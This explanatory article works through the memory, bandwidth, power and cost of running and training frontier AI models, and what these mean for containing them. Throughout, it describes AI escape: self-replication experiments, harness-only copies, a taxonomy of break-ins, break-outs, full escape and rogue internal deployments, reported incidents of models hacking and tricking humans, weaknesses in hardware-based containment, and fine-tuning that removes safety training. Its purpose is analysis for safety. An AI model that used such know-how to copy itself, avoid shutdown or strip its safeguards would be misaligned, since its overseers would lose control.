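# The hardware large AI models need, and what it means for containing them

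## What do running, copying and containing an AI model mean?

A large AI model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights, which its developer sets by training the model. In training, a computer runs enormous amounts of text through the model, compares its prediction of each next piece of text with what actually came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction. Each of these numbers is also called a parameter, and people usually measure a model's size by how many parameters it has. Small models have about a billion, and the largest have trillions.

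A model's weights stay fixed after training, and running the finished model to get output is called inference. The model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. It writes one token at a time, and after each one the computer adds it to the text and runs the longer text through the weights to get the next. Each token takes billions of multiplications, most of which can happen at the same time. An ordinary processor is very fast but does only a few things at once, so large models run on accelerators, which do thousands at once and have fast memory close by to supply the weights without much delay. Most accelerators are GPUs, chips first designed for computer graphics, such as Nvidia's A100 and H100. "Compute" means computing power in general, and it is counted in accelerators, operations or accelerator-hours. Training a large model takes far more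 compute than running one copy, and a model that escaped its developer's control would need only enough for inference.

Anyone with a model's weights and suitable hardware can run it, so a developer's decision to publish the weights or keep them private affects who can run the model themselves. The Chinese company Alibaba lets anyone download the weights of many of its Qwen models, which makes them open-weight models. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private, on servers they control. Their customers send text to the model and get text back through an API, a channel by which one program makes requests of another, without receiving the weights.

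A model on its own only turns text into more text. To book a flight or break into a server, it needs a harness, which is ordinary software that sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, carries out the action it calls for and puts the result into the next prompt. A model working in such a loop is an agent. The computer scientist Cal Newport describes a common refinement in *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*. After many rounds the prompt becomes so long and cluttered that it may confuse the model, so the main loop hands a single step to a second loop, which starts with a fresh prompt and sends back only its result. The second loop can do the same with a third. One task can involve many agents this way, all using the same weights. The harness needs little computing power, so it can run on a laptop while the model it calls runs in a data centre on another continent.

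### A file and a working copy

Weights are a file, or a set of files, and any computer with enough disk space can hold them. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes putting a billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma 3 family on the cheap single-board computer that already ran part of the house. Compressed, the model was a 768 MB file, smaller than many films. Running it required a runtime (the program that loads weights into memory and does the arithmetic of inference), the board's 4 GB of memory and a power supply. The model also needed something to act on, so Saxton gave it three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules, then switched on a garage light that was not on the list.

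The same parts appear on a larger scale in an experiment by Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous capabilities in AI. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) asked agents to break into a second computer and set up a working copy of a model there. This is called self-replication when the model copies itself. The researchers divided the copying into four steps: finding the weights on the first machine, transferring them to the second, starting the runtime, and receiving an answer from the new copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered. Some models broke in much more often than they produced a working copy. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, took full control of the target in 36% of the runs in which it did not refuse the task, but it never produced a copy that answered.

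Palisade had also supplied the target computers and chosen ones with accelerators, so the agents never had to look for any. Most computers on the internet have none. A copy needs electricity for as long as it runs, and a network connection to do anything beyond its own machine. Weights stored on a disk need neither, and they will work just as well on hardware that a thief gets a year later. Stolen weights are therefore still a problem for their developer even if the thief cannot yet run them.

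### Copies with and without weights

Each copy in Palisade's experiment had its own weights and ran inference on its own machine, so it depended on nothing outside that machine once the transfer had finished. To stop such a copy, someone has to get access to its machine and to the machines running any further copies it has made.

An agent could also copy only its harness, instructions and notes to another computer, where the new program would send its requests to the same hosted model. The agent may need to move only a folder of text files and a password, so an API-dependent copy is far easier to make than one that carries the model's weights. In a discussion of *personality self replicators* on the forum LessWrong, a commenter said that OpenClaw, a program for running a personal agent on one's own computer, was very popular although it offered little benefit for its risks. Many people therefore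 already have harnesses of this type at home.

A provider can stop an API-dependent copy by closing the account it uses, because the harness can do nothing without the weights, which never left the provider's servers. Ordinarily, one company can stop every such copy at once if it knows which accounts they use. But an agent might hold the keys to several accounts, move to another company's model, or send its requests to an open-weight model on a hijacked computer, where no provider can cut it off.

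Reports of self-replication do not always make clear which model copied which. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also took part in Palisade's experiment, but both run behind an API, so neither could move its own weights. The researchers gave them Qwen's weights to install instead. When Claude succeeded, the model it had copied was Qwen, weights included. In the spring of 2026 there was even less evidence of self-replication outside the laboratory. That May, Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quoted the security expert O'Reilly, who said that "malware has been moving copies of itself around for decades" but knew of nobody who had done it in the wild with a model running locally.

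### Four events that news reports call escape

Containing a model means keeping its weights and its actions within the limits its developer has set, and keeping the ability to stop it. Containment can fail in quite different ways, and people tend to call all of them "escape". *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), an August 2026 newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, describes models that got out of tests and hacked companies. A later heading in the newsletter, in which the models "escape internal testing", is more exact, because their weights had not moved.

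In October 2026, Sourbut set out four types of event in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*. Sourbut was concerned that people who confuse them will overreact to some and be complacent about others.

The most familiar is breaking in, where an agent gets into a computer system without the owner's permission. Sourbut compares this to ordinary cybercrime, which does trillions of dollars of damage a year but which the world largely manages, mostly by finding and fixing vulnerabilities. Some attempts rely on deceiving people. Transformer's *What the latest rogue AI incidents should teach us* reported in August 2026 that models the UK's AI Security Institute was testing had tried to trick humans into putting malware into an open-source software project. Throughout a break-in, the agent's weights stay on its developer's servers, so the victim's computer may carry out the agent's commands but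 does not run the model.

In a break-out, the agent reaches systems outside the environment its developer meant to keep it in, for instance by getting from a closed test network onto the internet. The weights again stay where they are. A break-out can coincide with a break-in, as it did when OpenAI's agents attacked the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in 2026. Roughly 700 agents joined that attack, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). But an agent that already has internet access can break into a company without a break-out.

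In a full escape, the model runs on hardware its developer does not control. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a 2024 analysis by a group that works on controlling untrustworthy models, describes a sequence in which the weights leave the data centre, the model runs elsewhere, and further training removes its safety training. The developer does not have to own the hardware to control it. AI companies rent much of their hardware, and a model on servers that its developer rents has not escaped. The term hardly fits an open-weight model, since thousands of strangers may be running it with the developer's permission. A copy of such a model would be alarming if no person had decided to run it.

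The last event is a rogue internal deployment, in which a model does unauthorised work on its own developer's hardware, perhaps through an extra copy that the monitoring does not cover. The closest type in Sourbut's scheme is insider infiltration. Redwood Research took this danger seriously early on because models that write software and do machine-learning research inside a company will probably need enough access to its systems to set up such a deployment.

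| Event | Where the weights are | Whose hardware runs the model | What stopping it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in | Where the developer put them | The developer's, owned or rented | The developer ends the agent's run |
| Break-out | Where the developer put them | The developer's, owned or rented | The developer ends the agent's run |
| Full escape | On computers outside the developer's control | Somebody else's: rented, borrowed or hijacked | Someone finds and stops every machine with a copy |
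| Rogue internal deployment | On the developer's systems, possibly in an extra copy | The developer's, owned or rented | The developer notices, then ends the run |

The table assumes a closed model that its developer hosts. An API-dependent copy belongs in the first two rows, even if its harness runs on a stranger's computer. When Sourbut wrote in October 2026, break-ins and break-outs had both happened. Full escape and insider infiltration were hypothetical, though he thought they might not be far off.

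### The infrastructure argument

Many people doubt that a full escape could ever amount to much, and their reason is the hardware. Their case, the infrastructure argument, rests on three premises:

1. A capable model needs special hardware.
2. That hardware is scarce, and a small number of companies control it.
3. The weights of such a model are hard to move.

These are supposed to imply that an escaped model would have nowhere to run, or would run somewhere people could switch it off.

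Each premise can be tested separately. To test the first, one tries to run a good model on poor hardware. In October 2026, Saxton relates, Anthropic ran a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 cheap television boxes, at about one word every three or four seconds. *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reported the company's warning that freely available models might be only months away from spreading across household gadgets by themselves. The premise matters only if "capable" means able to find new machines, set itself up there and avoid attention. A model that cannot keep to a list of three devices runs on almost anything, but its escape is not a concern. The hardware that a capable model needs may shrink as small models improve.

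Checking the second premise means counting chips and finding out what a stranger must show to rent one. For one version of their experiment, Palisade's researchers had no trouble renting four machines with a single accelerator each from three providers, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. But they were legitimate, paying customers, and the largest models need far more hardware than a single accelerator. Whether the third premise holds depends on the size of the files and how closely the developer watches its outgoing traffic, and for open-weight models it is false. In some of Palisade's successful runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this.

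If the weights of a closed model cannot leave the data centre, that alone rules out full escape. If they can leave, containment depends on both of the first two premises, that the model needs special hardware and that this hardware is scarce. So showing that weights can leak does not refute the argument, and neither does showing that a weak model runs on a television box.

The second half of the conclusion also assumes, though people seldom say so, that someone would notice the escaped copy, find the machine and have the authority to turn it off. Scarce hardware helps with this only to the extent that its owners know what is running on it. The whole argument also applies only to full escape, because an agent that breaks out of a test, or a model that does unauthorised work inside the company that built it, already has accelerators to run on.

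## What hardware does it take to run a frontier model?

The infrastructure argument assumes that a capable model needs special hardware. How special the hardware must be depends mainly on memory. The computer needs enough memory to hold the model's weights, and that memory has to deliver them to the processor quickly. Readers can calculate both requirements from a model's published size with fairly simple arithmetic, and check the results against measurements published by engineers who run open-weight models.

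### Memory for the weights

A computer stores each parameter in a fixed number of bits, and eight bits make a byte. The memory that the weights take up is therefore:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with a trillion parameters takes 2 TB at 16 bits per parameter, 1 TB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits. An H100 has 80 GB of fast memory, so the 16-bit version would fill 25 of them, and the 4-bit version could fit on seven.

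Engineers call the move to fewer bits quantization. The software divides the weights into small groups, stores a scale factor for each group, and rounds every weight to one of the few values the format allows. Four bits allow only sixteen values, but large models still work well. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) compares 8-bit and 4-bit versions of a large Korean model on eleven benchmarks. The average score fell from 78.95 to 78.19, while the memory needed to run the model fell from 646 GB to 370 GB. Memory fell by less than half because the engineers rounded only part of the model to 4 bits. The 4-bit version lost about 2.5 points on each of two mathematics tests and gained a point on a programming test, so some of these differences are probably noise. But the benchmarks consist of short tasks, and small errors have more chances to matter when an agent works for hours.

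The Chinese company Moonshot AI built the rounding into Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters released in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Kimi K3* page, the later stages of training took the 4-bit format into account, so the model learned to work with rounded weights. The rounding has therefore already made the published file smaller, and shrinking it much further would probably make the model worse.

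In practice, a model needs somewhat more memory than the formula gives. GLM-5.2, another large Chinese open-weight model, has 743 billion parameters, which take up 1,486 GB at 16 bits each. *GLM 5.2*, a recipe from the developers of the widely used runtime vLLM, lists a minimum of 1,786 GB, about a fifth more.

### Memory for the text

All users can share one set of weights, but each conversation also needs memory of its own. A model processes text in a stack of layers, and in most designs each layer compares the newest token with all the tokens before it. Recomputing the earlier tokens every time would be very slow. For each of them the computer therefore keeps two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in what engineers call the key-value cache. Its size is:

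cache size = 2 × bytes per number × numbers per head × heads × layers × tokens

The 2 stands for the key and the value. A head is one of several units in a layer that make the comparison in parallel, each with its own keys and values.

*All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, applies the formula to LLaMA 2 13B, an older model with 13 billion parameters. The model has 40 layers with 40 heads each and 128 numbers per head, so the cache for a text of 8,192 tokens takes 6.7 GB at 16 bits per number. The weights take 26 GB, so the caches for four users with texts of that length would take more memory than the model itself.

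Developers have since made the cache much smaller, often by letting several heads share the same keys and values. For Llama 3.1 70B, MinIO's *KV Cache Sizing* gives about 21 GB for 64,000 tokens of text, roughly the length of a 200-page book. That is less than half of what LLaMA 2 13B needed per token, even though the model is five times as large.

Kimi K3 accepts texts of up to a million tokens. A conventional cache stores separate keys and values for every head in every layer. K3 has 93 layers and 96 heads, so such a cache would take 4.8 TB for a text that long, about three times as much as the weights. Moonshot avoided this by redesigning the layers. According to *Kimi K3*, a page by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, only 24 layers keep a cache that grows with the text. Those layers store one compressed list of numbers per token, so the cache for a million tokens takes about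 29 GB. The other 69 layers keep a summary of fixed size and update it with each token. If the caches still outgrow the accelerators' memory, the software can move some of them to the server's ordinary memory and then to disk (SemiAnalysis, 2026), though reading them back is slower.

### Why memory also sets the speed

To write one token, an accelerator has to read every weight it uses from memory. With a single user it finishes the multiplications long before the next weights arrive, so the memory's bandwidth, the amount of data it delivers per second, puts a ceiling on the speed:

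tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token

Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models* gives the example of an H100 filled with weights. The chip must read all 80 GB to generate each token, which takes 24 milliseconds at 3.3 TB per second and limits it to about 42 tokens per second. A laptop whose memory delivers 100 GB per second would need 0.8 seconds per token for the same weights, even if it had room for them.

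Many large models now use a mixture of experts to avoid reading all their weights. Most layers contain many separate blocks of weights, called experts, and a small component called the router sends each token to a few of them. Kimi K3 has 896 experts in almost every layer and uses 16 of them per token, plus some weights that every token passes through, so 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters are active at a time. GLM-5.2 uses 39 billion of its 743 billion. Large 4, from the French company Mistral, also uses a mixture of experts, with 49 billion of its trillion parameters active (Franzen, 2026, *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*). Anyone has been able to download Large 4 since late October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*).

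A mixture of experts reduces the time spent reading weights for each token, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed. All the experts have to stay loaded because the next token may go to different ones. A Hugging Face user who worked out the hardware needed for GLM-5.2 warned others not to plan for its 39 billion active parameters alone.

Small computers also benefit from this design. Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which appears among the engineering tasks in *SWE-Serve* (2026), has 26 billion parameters but uses only about 4 billion for each token. At 4 bits per parameter, the full model takes up 13 GB and the active weights take up 2 GB. The laptop with 100 GB per second of memory bandwidth could read those active weights 50 times a second. If every token required all the weights, the laptop could read them only about eight times a second.

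### Why the chips need fast links

Kimi K3 is too large for any single accelerator, so engineers divide it among several. Usually each chip holds a slice of every layer, and the chips have to combine their partial results before any of them can go on. They do this several times per layer for every token. Erdil (2025), in the full paper behind Epoch AI's article, adds the delay to the time spent reading weights. For a single user, the result is roughly:

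time per token = layers × exchanges per layer × time per exchange + bytes read ÷ (chips × bandwidth per chip)

More chips read the model's weights faster, but each exchange of data between them takes longer because more chips are involved. Past a certain number, adding chips slows down a single copy of the model.

The connections between chips can matter more than the chips themselves. *Joint Effects of GPU Server Topology, Parallelism, and Congestion Control* (2026) simulates Kimi K3 in 192 arrangements that vary the server wiring, the network between servers and how the model is divided. On average, communication took 89% of the time, and the slowest arrangement took more than 15 times as long as the fastest. Someone with enough accelerators but poor connections between them would have much less computing capacity than the chip count suggests.

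Distance makes this far worse. Erdil assumes that a message between neighbouring chips takes about a microsecond and that a standard model needs four exchanges per layer. Kimi K3 would then need 372 exchanges per token. If each took ten milliseconds, a plausible delay between computers on the internet, they would add almost four seconds to every token. Giving each machine a few complete layers would require far fewer exchanges, but most machines would then sit idle while one worked on a user's token.

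### One copy of Kimi K3

Kimi K3's files came to 1,561 GB when the cloud company Hyperstack downloaded them, more than the 1,400 GB that 2.8 trillion parameters would take up at 4 bits each. SemiAnalysis' list of the model's parts explains the difference. The experts hold about 2.72 trillion parameters, and each group of 32 shares a scale factor. This raises the average from 4 bits per parameter to about 4.25, so the experts take up 1,446 GB. Moonshot left most of the other parameters, about 55 billion, unrounded at 16 bits, which adds about 111 GB. The total is within 1% of the measured size.

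Nvidia's B300 accelerator has 288 GB of memory, so six of them could hold the files. Servers usually come with eight, and vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) gives one such server as the minimum. Spheron, another cloud company, calculates that this leaves about 743 GB for caches and working space. Eight of the slightly older B200s are about 25 GB short of holding the files, so running the model on B200s takes two servers. Hyperstack got the model running on 32 H100s. SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide to a rival runtime, also lists set-ups with eight AMD accelerators or 32 of Huawei's Ascend cards, so the model does not depend on Nvidia's chips.

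Speed is harder to predict. For each token, the chips read about 26 GB of expert weights and 111 GB of unrounded weights, 137 GB in total. Eight B300s together read 64 TB per second, which limits them to about 470 tokens per second. vLLM measured 111 tokens per second on eight accelerators of the same generation, and only 118 on sixteen.

Erdil's formula partly explains why the extra eight chips helped so little. With his estimate of the exchange times, it gives 286 tokens per second on eight chips and 303 on sixteen. Both figures are far too high, perhaps because the formula describes simpler models under ideal conditions, but the predicted 6% gain from doubling the hardware matches the measured gain. By the same formula, a single copy of Kimi K3 would run fastest on about 13 accelerators.

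Speculative decoding, a software technique, increases speed much more than extra chips do. A small model predicts the next few tokens and the large one checks them all in a single pass, so one reading of the weights can yield several tokens. This raised vLLM's speed on eight accelerators from 111 to 331 tokens per second. Even 111 tokens per second is about 80 words per second, far faster than anyone reads.

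Nvidia sells eight B300s in a server called the DGX B300, which weighs 168 kg and draws 14.5 kW. That is about as much electricity as a dozen American homes use on average. An ordinary household circuit can't supply that much power, but a small workshop could. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the power would cost less than $1.50 an hour.

Renting the hardware costs far more than powering it. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour, or $2 per chip, the same price Erdil assumed a year earlier. That comes to about $1,500 a day, or $46,000 a month, for one copy of a frontier-size model. A server with eight B300s would be cheaper if each chip rented for less than $8 an hour. Runpod offers such a server and recommends it for testing and for a small number of simultaneous users. A large company could easily pay these sums and a well-funded criminal group could afford them, but either would have to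 keep paying for as long as it ran the model.

A copy of a model can run without accelerators if slow output is acceptable. A server with 2 TB of ordinary memory could hold Kimi K3. If the server's processor read memory at 0.4 TB per second, it could generate at most about three tokens per second. An agent would then need more than nine hours to finish a task that required writing 100,000 tokens, compared with 15 minutes on the eight accelerators vLLM tested.

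It is less certain how well Kimi K3 can stand in for the strongest closed models. In Moonshot's own tests from July 2026, it scored 88.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, against 88.0 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and 88.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on CritPt, a physics benchmark, scoring 23.4 against 28.6 for Fable 5 and 32.3 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes the size of its models, so any hardware figure for them is an estimate. If they are about as large as Kimi K3 and use the same 4-bit format, each would fit on the same kind of server. A model with ten trillion parameters, the size Nvidia uses in some of its performance projections, would take about 5.3 TB at 4 bits and fit on three servers with eight B300s each.

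### Many instances on one server

A single user wastes most of such a server, because the chips spend their time fetching weights and waiting for one another. Once an accelerator has read a weight, it can apply it to many users' texts at almost no extra cost. Engineers call this batching. For a model that uses all its weights for every token, the textbook chapter gives the shortest possible time for one step, in which every user gets one token:

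time per step = (users × cache size per user + bytes of weights) ÷ memory bandwidth

All users share one copy of the weights, but each user's cache takes up additional memory, which is why developers have worked hard to shrink the cache.

The chapter calculates generation speeds for LLaMA 2 13B on eight of Google's TPU chips, assuming a cache one-fifth of the original size. One user could get 240 tokens per second. With 64 users, each would get 59 tokens per second, for a total of 3,757. With the original cache, memory would run out at around 16 users, and the total would stay below 800.

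Adding users to a batch stops helping once the multiplications take longer than reading the weights. Beyond that point, which is about 240 users on the TPUs in this example, more users only slow each other down. A mixture of experts needs a larger batch to reach that point, because different users' tokens go to different experts. In Kimi K3, an expert handles one token in 56 on average, so a small batch still reads many weights that only one or two users need.

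One server with eight B300s can still run many instances of Kimi K3. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000, the SGLang software accepts up to 101 requests at once, although its developers published speeds only for up to 64. The limit comes from the fixed-size summaries, which take about 0.4 GB each. SGLang may reserve up to five per request so that it can return to an earlier point in the text. Speculative decoding needs more memory and lowers the limit to 68. Agents often work with much longer texts, which take up more of the cache, so fewer agents may fit.

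Larger systems produce far more tokens per chip when they serve many users than when they serve one. A lone user on eight accelerators gets about 14 tokens per second from each chip. The vLLM project reports more than 2,000 per chip with many users, and SGLang's developers reached about 3,000 in a test with 64 accelerators.

Batching also explains why API access is cheap. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, so the $64 hourly cost of Hyperstack's machines would buy about 4.3 million tokens. To match that price, someone renting the machines would have to generate nearly 1,200 tokens per second, which is only possible by running many requests at once. Running a single instance of a frontier model is therefore expensive, but adding dozens more on the same hardware costs very little extra.

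### From a phone to a rack

The largest single machine Nvidia sells is a rack, the GB300 NVL72. It contains 72 accelerators with 288 GB of memory each, or 20.7 TB in total. Lenovo, which builds a version of it, says it draws 135 kW, with peaks of up to 155 kW. Water carries away about 90% of the heat, so the rack needs plumbing as well as an industrial power supply. According to Nvidia, the links between the chips carry 130 TB per second, so all 72 can work on one model without going through a slower network.

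The next generation, Vera Rubin, is in full production. A Vera Rubin rack has the same amount of accelerator memory as a GB300 rack but reads it at 1,400 TB per second, up from 576. It therefore can't hold a larger model, but it should run the same model considerably faster.

| Hardware | Memory for the model | Power | Models that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone or laptop | Roughly 8 to 64 GB, shared with other programs | A few watts to about 100 W | The billion-parameter Gemma 3 on a phone; Gemma 4 26B-A4B (13 GB at 4 bits) on a good laptop |
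| One accelerator | 80 GB (H100) to 288 GB (B300) | Roughly 1 kW | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (35 GB at 8 bits); Llama 3.1 70B (70 GB at 8 bits) |
| Server with eight B300s | 2.3 TB | 14.5 kW | GLM-5.2 (about 465 GB at 4 bits); Mistral Large 4 (about 500 GB at 4 bits); Kimi K3 (1.56 TB). Closed models of similar size, by estimate |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 20.7 TB | 135 kW, up to 155 kW at peak | Several separate copies of Kimi K3, or one copy with room for many users. A ten-trillion-parameter model at 8 bits, by estimate |

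The sizes in the last column cover only the weights, so a model that barely fits leaves little memory for long texts or many users. People have run models on weaker devices than these, including the television boxes in Anthropic's demonstration, but very slowly. The hardware a model needs also depends on the format of its weights. At four bits per weight, GLM-5.2 would fit in the memory of two B300s, at least on paper, whereas the 16-bit version would need most of a server.

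Companies that serve the public use far more hardware than the minimum. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators for Kimi K3, eight times as many as the model needs to run at all. Nvidia's *Kimi-K3* recipes put one production copy on 32 H200s, a chip with more memory than the H100, but vLLM's *Kimi K3* recipe uses only 16. The extra chips hold more users' caches and keep responses fast when many people send requests at once.

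The most popular services need still more hardware. A personal blog's *Entries for July 14, 2026* estimates that one rack of the Vera Rubin generation could serve about 2,000 requests at once and produce 128,000 tokens per second. Google has spoken of hundreds of millions of tokens per second for its Gemini models, so the post estimates that one rack could handle about a thousandth of that traffic. A thousand racks would contain 72,000 accelerators. Nvidia expects a 100 MW site to hold about 40,000 of them, so the whole service would need about 180 MW. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of several, but the service would still draw thousands of times as much power as the 14.5 kW server that can run Kimi K3 for one user or a hundred.

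## What does it take to train a model and keep its data centre working?

One server with eight accelerators can run Kimi K3, but training a model of that size takes thousands of accelerators working together for weeks or months. An escaped model would need a cluster like that only if it tried to build a much better successor. Even without one, it would need electricity, repairs and replacement chips, all of which people provide today.

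### Why training needs more than inference

After the model has made its predictions for a batch of text, the training software works backwards through the layers to compute a gradient for every parameter, a number that shows how a small change in that parameter would affect the error. Another piece of software, the optimiser, uses the gradients to adjust the weights. The forward pass takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives engineers their usual estimate:

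training operations = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

In August 2026 Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford, started training a mixture-of-experts model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. The plan in Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026) is to train it on 18 trillion tokens in about three months. By the formula, that takes 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives 2.7 × 10²⁴ for a slightly larger number of tokens. The same amount of computing would let the finished model process nearly 60 trillion tokens.

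Training also takes more memory. The most common optimisers keep two running averages for every parameter, and the software usually stores an extra, more precise copy of the weights. With the working weights and the gradients, this typically comes to about 16 bytes per parameter, compared with half a byte for running a model at 4 bits. Training every parameter of a model as large as Kimi K3 would therefore take about 45 TB, roughly the combined memory of twenty servers with eight B300s each. The intermediate results of each step need additional memory.

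Those servers also have to be synchronised. Normally, groups of accelerators each hold a copy of the model and process different text, then combine their gradients before any group continues. Every server therefore has to wait for the slowest, whereas servers that only run a model can work independently. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, identifies the links between machines as one of the main obstacles to training a trillion-parameter model on shared public hardware.

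### The largest sites

The largest AI data centre operating in November 2026 is in New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic uses chips owned by Amazon. *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, part of the research group Epoch AI's database of large sites, traces its construction from satellite images, permits and press reports. Builders began clearing the land in February 2024, and the first seven buildings were running by June 2025. That October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said the site was running about 500,000 Trainium2 chips, which are accelerators that Amazon designs. Nine more buildings were in use by March 2026 and another two by October.

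The eighteen buildings can supply 1,037 MW to their computers and have about as much computing power as 818,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates that they cost $39.3 billion. Backup generators stand beside them, and outside air cools the chips directly, without the large cooling plant that many other sites have. Fourteen more buildings should bring the site to 1,925 MW and its cost to $72.9 billion by March 2028. These figures are estimates, as are many of the opening dates, which Epoch AI infers partly from when the roofs and generators look finished.

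According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, Colossus 2 (946 MW) and OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene (824 MW) each exceed San Diego's average power use of about 800 MW. The ranking could easily be wrong, since Epoch AI expects one in five of its power estimates to be off by more than a factor of 1.4. Epoch AI also finds that the record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

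Companies are planning for much more. Morales (2026) reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI to add another 660,000 AI GPUs this year* that the new GPUs would bring SpaceXAI's total close to 1.44 million, and that the company is building a 1.2 GW power plant to run them. OpenAI has leased a campus planned for 10 GW, according to Deutscher (2026) in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. A company may divide such a site among many jobs, so its largest training run may use only part of the site.

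### How long stolen hardware would take

Marin's run gives a realistic speed for modern accelerators. Huxiu reports that the run uses 11 of Nvidia's GB200 racks, which hold 792 accelerators. For the run to finish in three months, each accelerator has to perform about 440 trillion useful operations per second. The B300s in the server that can run Kimi K3 are about as fast at this kind of arithmetic, so eight of them would perform 3.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

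*Power & grid demand*, a page that reproduces Epoch AI's data, lists xAI's Grok 4 as the largest training run on record, at about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. It puts GPT-5 at about 6 × 10²⁵. Newer models may have taken more. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that a gigawatt site could support a run of 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

| Training run | Operations | One stolen server | A thousand servers |
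|---|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 24 years | 9 days |
| GPT-5 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 570 years | 7 months |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4,500 years | 4.5 years |
| What a gigawatt site could train | 3 × 10²⁷ | 27,000 years | 27 years |

The times assume that the hardware never breaks down and that a thousand servers work as efficiently as Marin's chips, which were equivalent to 99 servers. Less precise arithmetic might halve the times. Even then, a single server would be far too slow for frontier training. A thousand servers could repeat a run of GPT-5's size within a year if whoever held them had the data and the expertise. They would draw 14.5 MW, as much as about 12,000 American homes. They would also need fast links to one another, which servers stolen from a thousand different owners would not have.

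### Training over scattered machines

Internet connections are far too slow for training a large model with the ordinary method. Epoch AI gives the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model with 671 billion parameters. Exchanging one full set of gradients over a typical home connection, with an upload speed of 60 megabits per second, would take about eight days. The model's training involved roughly 235,000 such exchanges, so the run would last about 5,000 years.

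Researchers get around this by exchanging data less often. In a method called DiLoCo, each participant has a full copy of the model and trains it alone for up to 500 steps before combining its changes with everyone else's. Participants can also round the changes to a few bits and send only the largest ones.

The largest run completed this way appears to be the one that produced Covenant-72B, a model with 72 billion parameters trained on 1.1 trillion tokens of text. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026) let anyone join who could supply at least eight B200s. At least 70 participants joined during the run, and an average of 17 contributed at a time. Each repeatedly trained for 20 minutes, then spent about 70 seconds exchanging changes to the model that the software had compressed more than 146-fold, so the accelerators were computing 94.5% of the time.

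Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6% but did somewhat better on a test of everyday reasoning. However, LLaMA 2 came out in 2023, and by the formula above, training Covenant-72B took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations, roughly a thousandth of Grok 4's total.

Copies that train separately lose time to communication and also learn less from the same amount of computing. Epoch AI cites experiments in which going from one participant to eight had the same effect as cutting the compute by a third. If that trend continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as one in a data centre.

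Every participant in Covenant's run also had to hold the whole model. Orion-100B, a trial by the company Macrocosmos, avoided this by giving each of 16 accelerators a few layers. It ran three copies of the model this way, on 48 A100s in five American data centres. The developers shrank the data passing between the layers 64-fold, and training ran at about 65% of the speed of machines in one place, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*. They stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens to save money. At the 9,000 tokens per second they reached, they would have needed almost four years to process as much text as Covenant-72B did.

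Scattered training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while frontier training has grown about fivefold. Epoch AI still doubts that scattered training will catch up this decade, because developers would have to gather an enormous number of chips. The largest network active in late 2025 had about one three-hundredth of the effective speed of a leading data centre. Someone building a botnet to train a frontier model would face the same shortage of chips, and ordinary home computers would add little computing power.

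### What fine-tuning could still do

An escaped model, or someone who stole it, could change its behaviour by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a small amount of chosen text. Lidin and colleagues fine-tuned Covenant-72B on 14.8 billion tokens, mostly of example conversations. This took a little over 1% as much compute as the original training, and one server working at Marin's speed per chip could do it in three weeks. The resulting chat model scored 64.7% on a test of following instructions, compared with 40.7% for LLaMA-2-70B's chat version.

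The same process can remove a model's safety training, and doing so is a step in the sequence Redwood Research described. Fine-tuning every parameter of Kimi K3 would still take the 45 TB of memory. A common shortcut is to leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional ones, which brings the memory needed much closer to what inference takes. At Marin's speed, one server could train on a billion tokens this way in about two days, though a makeshift set-up would probably be slower.

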